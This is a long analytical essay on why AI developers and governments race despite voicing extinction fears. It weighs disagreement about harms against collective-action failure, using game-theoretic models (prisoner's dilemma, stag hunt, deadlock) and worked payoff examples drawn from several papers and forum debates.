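# Why coordination on AI risks fails: disagreement about harms or failure to act on shared views

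## The two explanations and the terms needed to compare them

Coordination on AI risk is joint action by companies and governments to limit dangers that none of them can remove alone. These dangers include AI-assisted cyberattacks, the loss of human control over systems more capable than people, and, at the extreme, human extinction. Many of those who warn of extinction are nevertheless building the technology. In May 2023, according to an account that William Kiely reproduced online, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the leaders of the other major laboratories signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

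Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares collect further examples in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) would kill everyone. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe between 10 and 25 per cent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave his odds of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI as "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Both men work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models at a given time.

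The disagreement explanation is that restraint fails because some actors think the harm is unlikely, small or outweighed by the benefits. The failure-to-act explanation is that restraint fails even though the actors share a view of the harm and would all prefer joint restraint. Katja Grace's *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) challenges both. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk, yet they all keep racing. Grace asks what would go wrong if the four talked it over and decided to pause together. They are rich and powerful, and one of them is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. They would also need China's leader, but Grace sees no obvious reason why they could not approach him, and suspects that they are not trying very hard. If so, they may not believe what they say, or each may expect the others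 to refuse.

### A dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum

The two explanations came into conflict in 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to work out how to do the most good. Nate Sharpe, a mechanical engineer, had written a post called "What if we just... didn't build AGI?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Sharpe blamed the race to build it on competition, money, military rivalry and momentum, and suggested that everyone might privately think the race was mad but not want to be the one urging caution.

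Matthew Barnett objected that no such secret consensus exists. Other people assign lower odds to extinction than effective altruists tend to, or give more weight to the upside, and he called this an ordinary disagreement over facts and values. He also didn't find the incentives especially perverse. Developers would die with everyone else if they destroyed the world and would collect enormous profits if they succeeded, so the people making the decision bear much of the harm and receive much of the benefit. He thought most senior executives want market share and profit, and would not accept a much higher risk of death to rule the world. People would still want longer lives and extraordinary wealth without any competition.

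Carl Shulman, who has written about AI risk for many years, answered that the coordination problem is real even among people who expect a good deal of danger. If a rival already runs a one-in-ten risk of killing everyone, the people at a second company would die in that disaster whether or not they hurried. They therefore weigh only the extra risk that their own haste adds against the large private gain from hurrying. A company a few months behind may sell access to its models at a loss while competitors earn margins of 50 per cent, and some leaders also fear what a rival would do with so much power. Once the second company has hurried, the rival faces a higher baseline risk and can reason in the same way. The total risk can climb in this way to a level that none of them would have chosen.

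Shulman thinks most company leaders who expect to build AGI would like a year or two for safety testing and engineering as they approach it, if their competitors were not pressing on. He does not claim that worried leaders secretly want a permanent ban on AI. He would not want one himself, even though he puts the chance of disaster above 10 per cent.

Barnett agreed that a slight lead can make the difference between a fortune and bankruptcy, and that AI would advance more slowly without competition. He denied only that the best pace for society is much slower than the present one, and he pointed out that export controls and tariffs already slow progress. As a test, he proposed looking at whether the laboratories lobby for slower progress everywhere. Shulman compares what worried developers do with what they would do if their rivals held back, while Barnett compares the present pace with the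 ideal one. Barnett's comparison depends heavily on the catastrophe probability, or *p*, which is an actor's own estimate of the chance that building the technology ends in disaster for everyone. Someone with a low enough *p* can accept all of Shulman's mechanism and still think the present pace is about right.

Sharpe dropped the claim that there is a hidden consensus and suggested that the rewards are so large, and the risks so diffuse and uncertain, that people have powerful incentives not to think too hard about the downsides. Barnett replied that advocates of a pause have motives for ignoring the benefits. Barnett himself has a financial stake through Mechanize, an AI company he co-founded, though he says he was arguing against AI risk and pause proposals before he had any plan to start a company. If Sharpe's revised explanation is right, the two explanations overlap, because the race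 produces some of the disagreement.

### Beliefs that people state and do not feel

Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the most alarmed writers on AI, see some truth in the trap as an explanation. An engineer at OpenAI can reason that OpenAI, or failing that Google, will destroy the world with or without one more employee, and meanwhile the job pays six or seven figures. Musk has said that AI was coming whether he built it or not, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. But they think that as an account of most people in the industry, this explanation is "somewhat overdoing things".

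Yudkowsky and Soares instead blame a mixture of ordinary failings. The field has grown used to risk. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually discuss double-digit percentage odds of catastrophe. Founders are optimistic about their own projects, and they face few hard tests in a young field. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that many people who talk about the danger don't believe in it the way they believe in checking for traffic before crossing a street. Selection also matters, since the people who took the danger fully to heart did not start AI companies. A few people do not mind the prospect. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all and humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

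Most of this fits the disagreement explanation, although the disagreement is, oddly, between what a person says and what that same person expects to happen. Two executives who both say 20 per cent may have very different expectations. The evidence is thin, however. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are guessing what other people think, and since they consider the danger close to certain, they are bound to think that anyone who carries on at 20 per cent has not understood it. Their best argument is that engineers now say China will build superintelligence if they do not, but did not give this reason when OpenAI began. They add that a person who dreaded both outcomes would at least mention a treaty. Even this argument is weaker than it seems. By Shulman's account, fear of a rival was present at the founding of OpenAI, which Musk backed largely because he feared Google's leadership.

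### Collective action and three games

The failure-to-act explanation describes a collective-action problem. The economist Mancur Olson gave the idea its standard form in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If everyone in a group enjoys some good whether or not they helped provide it, each member does best to leave the work to the others, and the group may go without something all its members want. Olson thought small groups escape this problem more often than large ones, partly because a single member may gain enough from the good to provide it alone. Safety from an AI catastrophe is a good of this kind, and Grace's question has force because it concerns a group of only four, which by Olson's reasoning should have a better chance of escaping the problem than a large group.

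An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker, who has no reason to count it. It can exist without a race. A single developer with no rivals would still expose eight billion people to its mistakes. Barnett is right that such a developer has its own survival to consider, but someone who risks their own life has weighed only that life, and the risk may look very different to everyone else exposed to it. An agreement among developers could not solve this problem, because there would be only one developer.

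Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, models the race with three simple games. In each game, two sides, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. The games differ only in how the sides rank the four possible outcomes.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint restraint to a joint race.

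| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | Second best for both | Worst for A, best for B |
| A races | Best for A, worst for B | Third best for both |

The rankings in *Why AGI is not like climate change* fit this table. A side scores highest if it builds AGI while the other refrains, and lowest if it is left behind. The top score rests on beliefs, for instance that the winner could permanently end strategic competition or capture most of the value of automation. These beliefs can drive the race even if they are false, as long as the decision-makers hold them.

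In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each leave to chase a hare.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | Best for both | Worst for A, second best for B |
| A races | Second best for A, worst for B | Third best for both |

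Here nobody gains by cheating a partner who holds back, and a side races only because it fears the other will. An essay in Time gives a reason to think AI could be like this. In a classic arms race one party can get ahead and win, but with AI the winner may be the AI, in which case rushing is a losing move. Much depends on details such as how much a slower pace improves safety and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster.

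In a deadlock, both sides prefer a joint race to joint restraint, so that by their own lights nothing has failed.

| Deadlock | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | Third best for both | Worst for A, best for B |
| A races | Best for A, worst for B | Second best for both |

Barnett thinks the developers are roughly in this position. The table leaves out everyone who is neither A nor B, and they may be much less content. The game it shows differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that the second- and third-best outcomes are swapped. An observer who sees only that two sides are racing cannot tell which of the three games they are playing.

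An example from Sharpe shows how close the two explanations are. Two people can each push a button. The first push has a 10 per cent chance of killing both, and every push raises the risk of the next by ten percentage points. If they survive a push, whoever pushed gets $1 million. Sharpe's point was that the two can agree on all these facts and each still have reason to push first if the other might. Whether they have that reason depends on how much they value staying alive, which Sharpe left out.

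If each person values their life at $6 million and neither pushes the button, each has $6 million. Pushing first gives a 90 per cent chance of $7 million, worth $6.3 million, while letting the other person push gives a 90 per cent chance of $6 million, worth $5.4 million. A second push carries a 20 per cent risk and is not worth making for either person. If both race to push first and are equally likely to succeed, each can expect $5.85 million, which is less than if neither had pushed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At $10 million a life it becomes a stag hunt, because even an unopposed push is worth only $9.9 million, though each would still rather race ($9.45 million) than let the other push ($9 million). At $4.2 million it is narrowly a deadlock, because racing is worth $4.23 million to each. The two people agree about every probability in all three cases.

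### What there is to agree about

People can agree about a harm in several ways. One is to agree on its probability, but the figures people quote are often for different events. Legg's range is for human extinction soon after human-level AI, and Amodei's is for a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Barnett's figure of around 1 per cent is for the extinction this century of all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AIs. One person could accept both Barnett's figure and Amodei's without contradiction.

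People can also agree on the probability of a harm but disagree about how bad it would be. Barnett accepts a small but credible risk that the human species will die out. He thinks extinction would be very bad but would not destroy all value in the universe, because he expects digital minds to have most of the future's relationships, discoveries and joys.

Who bears the harm is a separate question. Barnett himself observes that only a small number of people are choosing whether to develop AI, while the vast majority have no part in the decision. A government and a company could agree on every estimate and still disagree because the government's voters are exposed to the risk without owning the company's shares.

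Barnett weighs the benefits of AGI with his own family in mind. He thinks some of them will probably die before the medical breakthroughs arrive if AGI is delayed by many years. *Against racing to AGI* disputes a different benefit, the strategic one. It questions whether winning the race would allow complete domination over the losers, and argues that racing is much more dangerous than its supporters think. It concludes that even powerful states misjudge their own interest when they race.

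The remaining question is whether restraint would help. Barnett is not convinced that delay would lower *p* much. Shulman, who is far more worried, opposes a US-only pause because he thinks it would narrow the US lead over China and leave less time to spare for safety work when that time matters most. He would support an agreement between governments if it had enough support to last.

### From belief to joint action

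Several steps separate a belief about harm from an agreement that holds, and any of them can fail. An actor has to judge the harm in all the respects just described. It then has to prefer joint restraint to a joint race, and even an actor that fears the harm may think the benefits are worth the risk. In the disagreement explanation, coordination fails at one of these two steps, while in the failure-to-act explanation it fails at a later one.

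An actor that wants joint restraint must also know that the others want it. In a stag hunt, this is nearly the only obstacle to cooperation. Strictly speaking, it requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Even if A is sure that B wants restraint, A may still race if it suspects that B doubts whether A wants restraint.

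Then they have to agree on terms. Some may want a ban, others a pause of a year or two, and others only pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* illustrates the difficulty with two people who want to go to a concert together and must choose between Bach and Stravinsky. In one version, Stravinsky gives them more total enjoyment, while Bach divides it more equally. Both are reasonable grounds for choosing, but if each person insists on a different one, they may end up at separate concerts. The paper is concerned with AI systems that bargain with one another, but companies and states can face the same problem, since a freeze at present levels, for example, would suit whoever is ahead.

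The last step is compliance. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side still gains by cheating after it signs, so the parties need verification (outside checks that each party keeps to the agreed limit) and a penalty for violations. In a stag hunt, inspections mainly reassure each side that the others are complying. The harder compliance looks, the more belief the earlier steps require. Shulman points out that governments would need much more conviction about the danger to restrain themselves alongside a rival state than to restrain their own companies in a world without foreign competition. A *p* high enough for a domestic law may therefore be too low for a treaty, in which case distrust and doubt about the danger could each partly explain why there is no treaty.

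## How beliefs about catastrophe decide which game developers are playing

In Sharpe's button example, the two people agreed on every probability, and the game changed with the value they put on their own lives. The game can also change with *p* while every value stays fixed. Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, works through this case in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The post responds to people who think the race leaves no room for agreement. One of them, Hunter Ash, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on a country being able to build a bomb and keep it in reserve, but people who fear AGI see building it as the same act as firing it. A side that holds back therefore has nothing to retaliate with if its rival builds AGI in secret and keeps control of it. Ash concludes that the logic of deterrence fails unless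 *p* is well above 50 per cent.

### Four payoffs and two thresholds

Papenhausen's model has two sides, A and B, and each decides whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, nothing happens and both score 0. If one side builds and keeps control of its AI, it gets W, the value of winning, and the other side gets L, the value of losing. If the builder loses control, both get D, the value of catastrophe, which is a large negative number. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Papenhausen assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or stop it from appearing. Only the winner's AI matters, then, and *p* is the same whether one side builds or two. A's expected payoffs are:

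| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | (1 − *p*)L + *p*D |
| A builds | (1 − *p*)W + *p*D | (1 − *p*)(W + L)/2 + *p*D |

If B builds, A faces *p*D whether or not it builds too, so the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds. Building then gains A (1 − *p*)(W − L)/2, which is positive as long as winning beats losing and catastrophe is not certain. So *p* affects A's choice only if B holds back. In that case A gets 0 from holding back and (1 − *p*)W + *p*D from building, so it prefers to build only when *p* is below W/(W − D).

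Because D is negative, the denominator is the value of winning plus the size of the catastrophe. Someone who thinks catastrophe is as bad as winning is good has a threshold of 50 per cent, the only case in which Ash's figure is right. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and at 99 times it is 1 per cent. Papenhausen calls nine a fairly conservative ratio and 99 plausible, because catastrophe here means a complete loss of human control and probably extinction.

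The formula does not include the value of losing, because A can lose only if B builds, and the temptation to cheat arises when B does not build. So however much A fears losing, that fear cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

A deadlock depends on a different comparison, between a joint race and joint restraint. If M is the average of W and L, both sides prefer the race when *p* is below M/(M − D). In the main version of the model, Papenhausen sets L equal to −W, so the winner takes from the loser exactly what it gains. M is then zero, and no positive *p* produces a deadlock. Barnett's position requires that the loser suffers less than the winner gains, or even benefits. This case matters for explaining why restraint fails, because if both sides prefer the race, there is no coordination failure to explain. Papenhausen allows for it in a footnote but says that nothing much interesting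 follows.

### The same developers at 1, 5 and 20 per cent

An illustrative case has W = 1, L = −0.5 and D = −9, using Papenhausen's ratio of nine and a loser who suffers half as much as the winner gains. M is then 0.25, so the upper limit of the deadlock is 0.25/9.25, or about 2.7 per cent. The temptation to build alone ends at 10 per cent.

| Each side's payoff | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
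|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build while the other holds back | 0.90 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | 0.16 | −0.21 | −1.60 |
| Hold back while the other builds | −0.59 | −0.93 | −2.20 |
| Game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

If developers put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, a treaty would leave each side 0.16 points worse off, so neither wants one. At 5 per cent, both would be better off with a treaty, but each would break it if it could. At 20 per cent, a developer whose rival is holding back would lose 1 point by building, which is as much as winning is worth. It would still build if its rival did, because building would then give it −1.60 and holding back would give it −2.20.

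The change at 10 per cent is more gradual than the game's change of name suggests. Just above the threshold, a developer gives up almost nothing by cheating and loses a good deal if it alone holds back. At 11 per cent, holding back is the better choice only if the developer is at least 87 per cent sure that the other will too. At 20 per cent it needs to be 38 per cent sure, and at 50 per cent only about 9 per cent. If L, the value of losing, were −5, the confidence needed at 20 per cent would rise from 38 to 71 per cent. Ash's fear of being at a rival's mercy is therefore a good reason to distrust an agreement, though not a reason to cheat on one.

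Unequal chances of winning can also put the two sides in different games. Suppose A would win four races out of five, and both sides know it. At *p* = 5 per cent, the joint race is now worth about 0.2 to A and −0.6 to B, so A prefers the race and B wants a treaty. This still fits the disagreement explanation as defined here, because for A the benefits outweigh the harm. But no amount of evidence would settle it, since the two sides already agree about the danger, the stakes and who is ahead.

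Papenhausen thinks most of the people in charge already consider catastrophe likely enough to make the game a stag hunt. Musk and Amodei have each put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said it is not zero, and Hassabis has called it probably non-negligible. Given these beliefs, Papenhausen argues, cooperation with China should be possible, at least in game theory. That holds only if the executives also accept the ratio of nine, which can't be inferred from a stated *p*. An executive who put *p* at 25 per cent would still be tempted to build alone if they thought winning was as good as catastrophe was bad.

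### A 1 per cent believer against a 20 per cent believer

So far both sides have had the same estimate of *p*. Now suppose A puts *p* at 1 per cent and B puts it at 20 per cent, with everything else unchanged. Each side acts on its own estimate and knows the other's. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) makes the same assumption about racers who disagree about how much safety costs. A builds regardless of what B does. B would hold back if A did too, but it knows A will build, so it also builds and gets −1.60 instead of the −2.20 it would get by holding back alone.

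A would not sign even an unbreakable treaty to stop the race, because it estimates that it does better by racing. An observer could easily miss this and conclude that A and B are failing to act on a shared view, and that a treaty with inspectors would solve the problem. Both developers acknowledge the danger. B truthfully says that the race is dangerous and that it would stop if A did, and A may say in public, also truthfully, that AI carries some risk of catastrophe.

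Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, warns against a related mistake. She imagines several cities each hauling a wooden horse through their gates, afraid that an enemy will get its treasure first. No one knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and seeing other cities haul theirs in doesn't help settle it. She argues that people can race even when their situation doesn't reward racing. In the mixed pair, B has a reason to race only because of what A believes, while A is not trapped at all.

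The gap between two developers' estimates of catastrophe is a poor guide to how much their disagreement matters. Developers at 12 and 60 per cent are both in a stag hunt, so they can still hold back together despite disagreeing about the number. Developers at 2 and 4 per cent are much closer, but only one of them wants a treaty. Moving A from 1 to 3 per cent would do more for an agreement than moving B from 20 to 90, because A would then want joint restraint. A would still cheat at 3 per cent if it could, but above 10 per cent it would no longer want to.

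### Why other models give other answers

Grace (2022) argued against the prisoner's dilemma model well before Papenhausen. *Let's think about slowing down AI* starts with an arms race in which weapons cost one unit to build and the player with more weapons takes all the other's belongings, worth ten. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but Grace then adds a 50 per cent chance that any building at all destroys everything. Building alone now has an expected payoff of −1, joint building −6, and holding back while the other builds −10, so each player wants to do whatever the other does.

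With Grace's payoffs, the temptation to build alone ends when the risk of extinction reaches 45 per cent, far above the 10 per cent in the worked example. This is because her players lose only ten units to extinction, and they would lose the same ten if a rival won. Grace says she made the numbers up, so the 45 per cent is not an estimate of the real threshold. Because building itself also lowers a player's payoff, neither player wants to build above 90 per cent, even if the other does.

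Grace takes her argument further in a second model, where each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and the rival puts everything into speed. Badly controlled AGI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival is somewhat more likely to make poor use of a victory. Although these assumptions seem to favour hurrying, the best choice is to put everything into safety and give up on finishing first, because half of one's safety work carries over to the rival. In Papenhausen's model, the catastrophe term drops out once B builds, since nothing A does can change the risk. The term stays in Grace's model because A can make B's AI safer. Her result depends on the rival using the work, and she reports that some of her friends doubt it would. She also doubts that her models are very good.

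#### Whether a second builder adds to the danger

In her essay for Time, Grace compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person thinks of sprinting because Bob might sprint first and less carefully. In such a case, it matters a great deal whether a second sprinter puts more strain on the ice. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer isolates this question in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). He considers two parties who may each set off recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. Each party gains 1 from starting this process and nothing from the other party starting it. Each process started causes an expected damage of *r* to both parties.

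If the damage adds up, two processes cost everyone 2*r*. Both parties are then happy to go ahead together when *r* is below ½, they face a prisoner's dilemma when it is between ½ and 1, and neither should go ahead when it is above 1, even if the other does. No value of *r* produces a stag hunt. If the damage does not add up, because such processes either always end in disaster or never do, the parties are in a deadlock when *r* is below 1 and a stag hunt when it is above 1, and no value produces a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer expects the truth to be somewhere in between.

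A prisoner's dilemma can therefore have two causes. In Conitzer's game, it arises only when a second builder makes the world more dangerous, while in Papenhausen's it arises because the winner gains at the loser's expense, even though a second builder adds no danger. The two cases also differ in how well "they will do it anyway" justifies building. If risks add up and *r* is above 1, it doesn't justify joining in, because the party that joins hurts itself.

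Conitzer illustrates the stag hunt with two tenants of a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles. If the house is flammable, one lit candle will burn down both halves, so a tenant whose neighbour is already lighting candles may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds it odd that both tenants would end up lighting candles, since not lighting them is the natural choice. His best guess is that they do it out of habit, having always lit tiny candles without harm and carried on when the shop had only large ones. AI companies may likewise have raced safely enough with weaker systems and gone on expecting everyone to race.

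#### Whether holding back means going without

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, seems from its title to contradict both Grace and Papenhausen. It models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One country or the other is certain to develop AGI. Coming first is worth F and coming second is worth S, both positive. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance *x*, less than one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the added danger.

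The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(F − S) is greater than *c*. The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting *c*. With F = 10, S = 2 and *x* = ¼, the gain is 2. At *c* = 1, a country gets 7 if it accelerates alone, 6 if neither accelerates, 5 if both do and 3 if only its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At *c* = 3, the payoffs are 5, 6, 3 and 1 in the same order, and the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Their result, like Papenhausen's, therefore depends on how large the players think the danger is.

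However, Papenhausen's *p* is the whole risk of building AI, while RAND's *c* is only the risk that haste adds. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent with care and 31 per cent without would be far inside Papenhausen's stag hunt because the total risk is high, but could easily be in RAND's prisoner's dilemma because haste adds only one percentage point. Shulman's reasoning about a company that hurries because its rival is already dangerous also concerns a case where hurrying adds little risk.

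The RAND game also has no deadlock, because the countries lose nothing if both are cautious. If both accelerate instead, each has the same even chance of the same prize but also incurs *c*, so both are always worse off. No player in this game can hold Barnett's opinion that a slower pace would sacrifice too much. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the benefits and risks alike, which rules out the mixed pair. Their model can therefore show how countries with shared views could fail to act, but it cannot rule out disagreement as the cause. They list unequal payoffs, and a cost that rises when both countries accelerate, among the changes that could alter the game.

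A government can therefore be in two games at once, one over a lasting ban and one over pacing. Papenhausen's zero payoff, where nobody builds and nothing happens, suits the analysis of a ban, while RAND's baseline, where AGI still comes, suits pacing. A government might prefer a race to a ban but joint pacing to a race. Shulman's own position is close to this.

#### Whether one side can lower the risk alone

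Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, fix the risk of racing at 15 per cent, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and vary the cost of catastrophe instead. A state either races or pauses, and a winner that paused causes no catastrophe. One state may be ahead of the other. They find four regimes:

- In Preemption both states race, because the fear of being overtaken outweighs the fear of catastrophe. Prisoner's dilemmas fall in this regime.
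- In Trust each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, so this is the stag hunt.
- In Safe Harmony each state pauses whatever the other does.
- In Subversion the state that is ahead pauses, while the one behind sees a chance to overtake and races.

Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything and the better-placed state is quite likely to win. The paper's formulas then give Preemption if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, Trust if it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, and Safe Harmony if it is worse than that. If one state instead has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, and catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, the game is Subversion. A smaller advantage for the winner or more uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence lowers the thresholds.

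At a ratio of nine and a risk of 15 per cent, Roussel and colleagues' model falls just inside Safe Harmony, while Papenhausen's gives a stag hunt. The results differ because the models treat a pause differently. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses against a racing rival of equal strength still finishes first about 18 per cent of the time, and then the world is safe. A unilateral pause therefore cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent. This seems to overstate the benefit of a moratorium, because a state that had really stopped would never finish first. If its chance of winning were zero, the catastrophe term would drop out again and Safe Harmony would disappear. "Pause" here fits slower and more careful development better than a halt.

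The model by Roussel and colleagues has no deadlock either, for the same reason as the RAND model. They treat the harm from a catastrophe as a fact that both states face, and leave differing beliefs about it to future work.

A developer can also lower the risk by adjusting its speed over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, and widening that gap never reduces the danger. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium (a pattern of play from which neither firm gains by departing alone) and pacing is not. When the risk is moderate, both are equilibria, and when it is high, only pacing is. The firm in front can reduce the danger by stopping, because only the leading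 system affects it, and its rival can see that it has stopped. Faster progress in safety helps pacing, but even very fast progress does not remove the racing equilibrium. The firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits, so this restraint requires no concern for anyone else.

Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, in which AGI could arrive in any round and countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, the threat of permanent acceleration can keep both countries at the baseline pace, provided that they earn more in the meantime when both are cautious than when both rush. If AGI is likely to come soon, the threat has little time to work and the prize matters more.

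### What winning is worth

All the thresholds in Papenhausen's model depend on W, and a commenter on the post argued that W could be as large as the loss from catastrophe or larger. Doom would kill everyone now alive, but a winner might direct the resources of the whole reachable universe towards its own values. The commenter set this objection aside, saying that real decision-makers do not do utilitarian sums, and argued instead that for an individual in power, building superintelligence quickly could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less for ever.

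Papenhausen replied that most decision-makers, at least in government, do not take life extension into account, though heads of laboratories may well do so. The commenter expected decision-makers to start considering it at about the time they started taking extinction seriously, since both are fairly obvious consequences of believing in superintelligence. This seems right, and it weakens the hope that belief in powerful AI will by itself bring restraint, because the belief that raises *p* may also raise W.

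The commenter also doubted that losing would be so terrible, because a victorious rival would share many of the loser's values. Papenhausen answered that a milder defeat can create a deadlock at very low *p* but does not change the point where the stag hunt begins. That is correct if only L changes, but a cure for ageing would benefit the losers too, so it raises both W and L. If both rise by 9 in the worked example, making the shared benefit as large as the catastrophe, the deadlock extends to about 51 per cent and the stag hunt begins at about 53 per cent. That leaves almost no range for the prisoner's dilemma, and a developer who puts *p* at 20 per cent, and who previously wanted joint restraint, now prefers the race.

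The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most developed case of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares AI to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, because people will also die without superintelligence. In his simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left without it and about 1,400 with it, if medicine can keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then raises life expectancy as long as the chance of immediate universal death is below 97 per cent. In Papenhausen's terms, winning and losing are both worth 1,360 extra years, and catastrophe means losing 40. Both thresholds are therefore 97 per cent, so there is no range between them in which the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

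The calculation counts only people who are already alive, and it ranks a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years above a certain 40. Few people would take that bet for themselves, let alone for their children. It also compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, the best choice is often to wait, usually for less than ten years, and longer if people care less about the distant future. Someone with these values would reject a permanent ban at 20 per cent but might still want every developer to wait a few years. If such people cared only about years of life, they would gain nothing by being first, so they would have no reason to cheat once they had agreed on how long to wait. They would have a reason if they also cared who won.

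## Why actors who agree on the danger may still race

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would do the same. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If both men mean what they say, they already want the same outcome. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both remarks in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so difficult.

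One subtraction in Papenhausen's model gives the simplest answer. Suppose A and B agree on *p* and on everything at stake, and A is sure that B will build. As the previous section showed, the catastrophe then cancels out, and building pays A more than holding back by

(1 − *p*)(W − L)/2.

With W = 1, L = −0.5 and *p* = 20 per cent, A gains 0.6 by building, and the gain would be the same if the catastrophe were a thousand times worse. A higher *p* shrinks the gain, because the prize has value to A only if A survives, but even at 90 per cent A gains 0.075. B can make the same calculation about A.

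### The suicide region

David Tan, a finance scholar, calls this subtraction the cancellation effect and builds a theory of the AGI race on it in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the model, two identical states are close to being able to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and ends the game. Longer safety research before deployment lowers *p*, with diminishing returns. If the AGI is safe, the state that deployed it gets almost all of its value V and the other gets almost nothing. If it is unsafe, both states are ruined and each suffers a loss C. The expected payoff is therefore (1 − *p*)V − *p*C − I for the state that deploys and −*p*C for the other.

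Both amounts include the ruin, so deploying first beats coming second whenever V is greater than I/(1 − *p*). But deploying first is better than nobody deploying only when V is greater than (I + *p*C)/(1 − *p*). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. In that range, a state deploys to avoid coming second, although it expects to be worse off than if nobody had deployed.

With *p* = 20 per cent, I = 1 and C = 9, states deploy at an expected loss when V is between 1.25 and 3.5. If V is 3, the state that deploys expects to lose 0.4, while the one that comes second expects to lose 1.8. Raising C to 90 widens the range to between 1.25 and 23.75, so a worse catastrophe makes states deploy at an expected loss over more values of V. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that waits normally survives, so the damage from war counts only against striking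 and greater damage deters a strike.

Even a state that waited until V reached 3.5 would deploy too early for the two states taken together, because it would count only its own ruin. Counting the rival's ruin as well raises the threshold to 5.75, which still leaves out everyone outside the two states.

The weak point in Tan's argument is the alternative it compares deployment with. In the suicide region, a state loses by deploying, so if its rival is holding back, it does better to hold back too. That makes the region a stag hunt, as defined earlier, and a worse catastrophe enlarges it. Tan and Papenhausen draw opposite conclusions from nearly the same algebra because Papenhausen asks what two sides could agree on, while Tan assumes the race is already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. Tan accepts that a state would stop and attend to safety if reliable monitoring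 showed that its rival could not deploy for a long time.

Still, a state may have good reason to expect its rival to deploy. If V keeps growing, it will eventually pass 3.5, and each state will then want to deploy whatever the other does. A state that sees this coming would rather deploy slightly earlier, at a small expected loss, than wait and lose 1.8. Its rival can foresee that and plan to deploy earlier still, and the reasoning can continue down to V = 1.25. Tan's proof compares payoffs at the moment of deployment rather than following these steps, and it leaves the best time to deploy for later work.

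Tan also names some simplifications. The model has only two players, who learn about safety at the same fixed rate and would be harmed equally by ruin. Tan expects the cancellation to hold with more players, since all of them would suffer the ruin. Unequal safety would change the result, because a state that thinks it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to go first.

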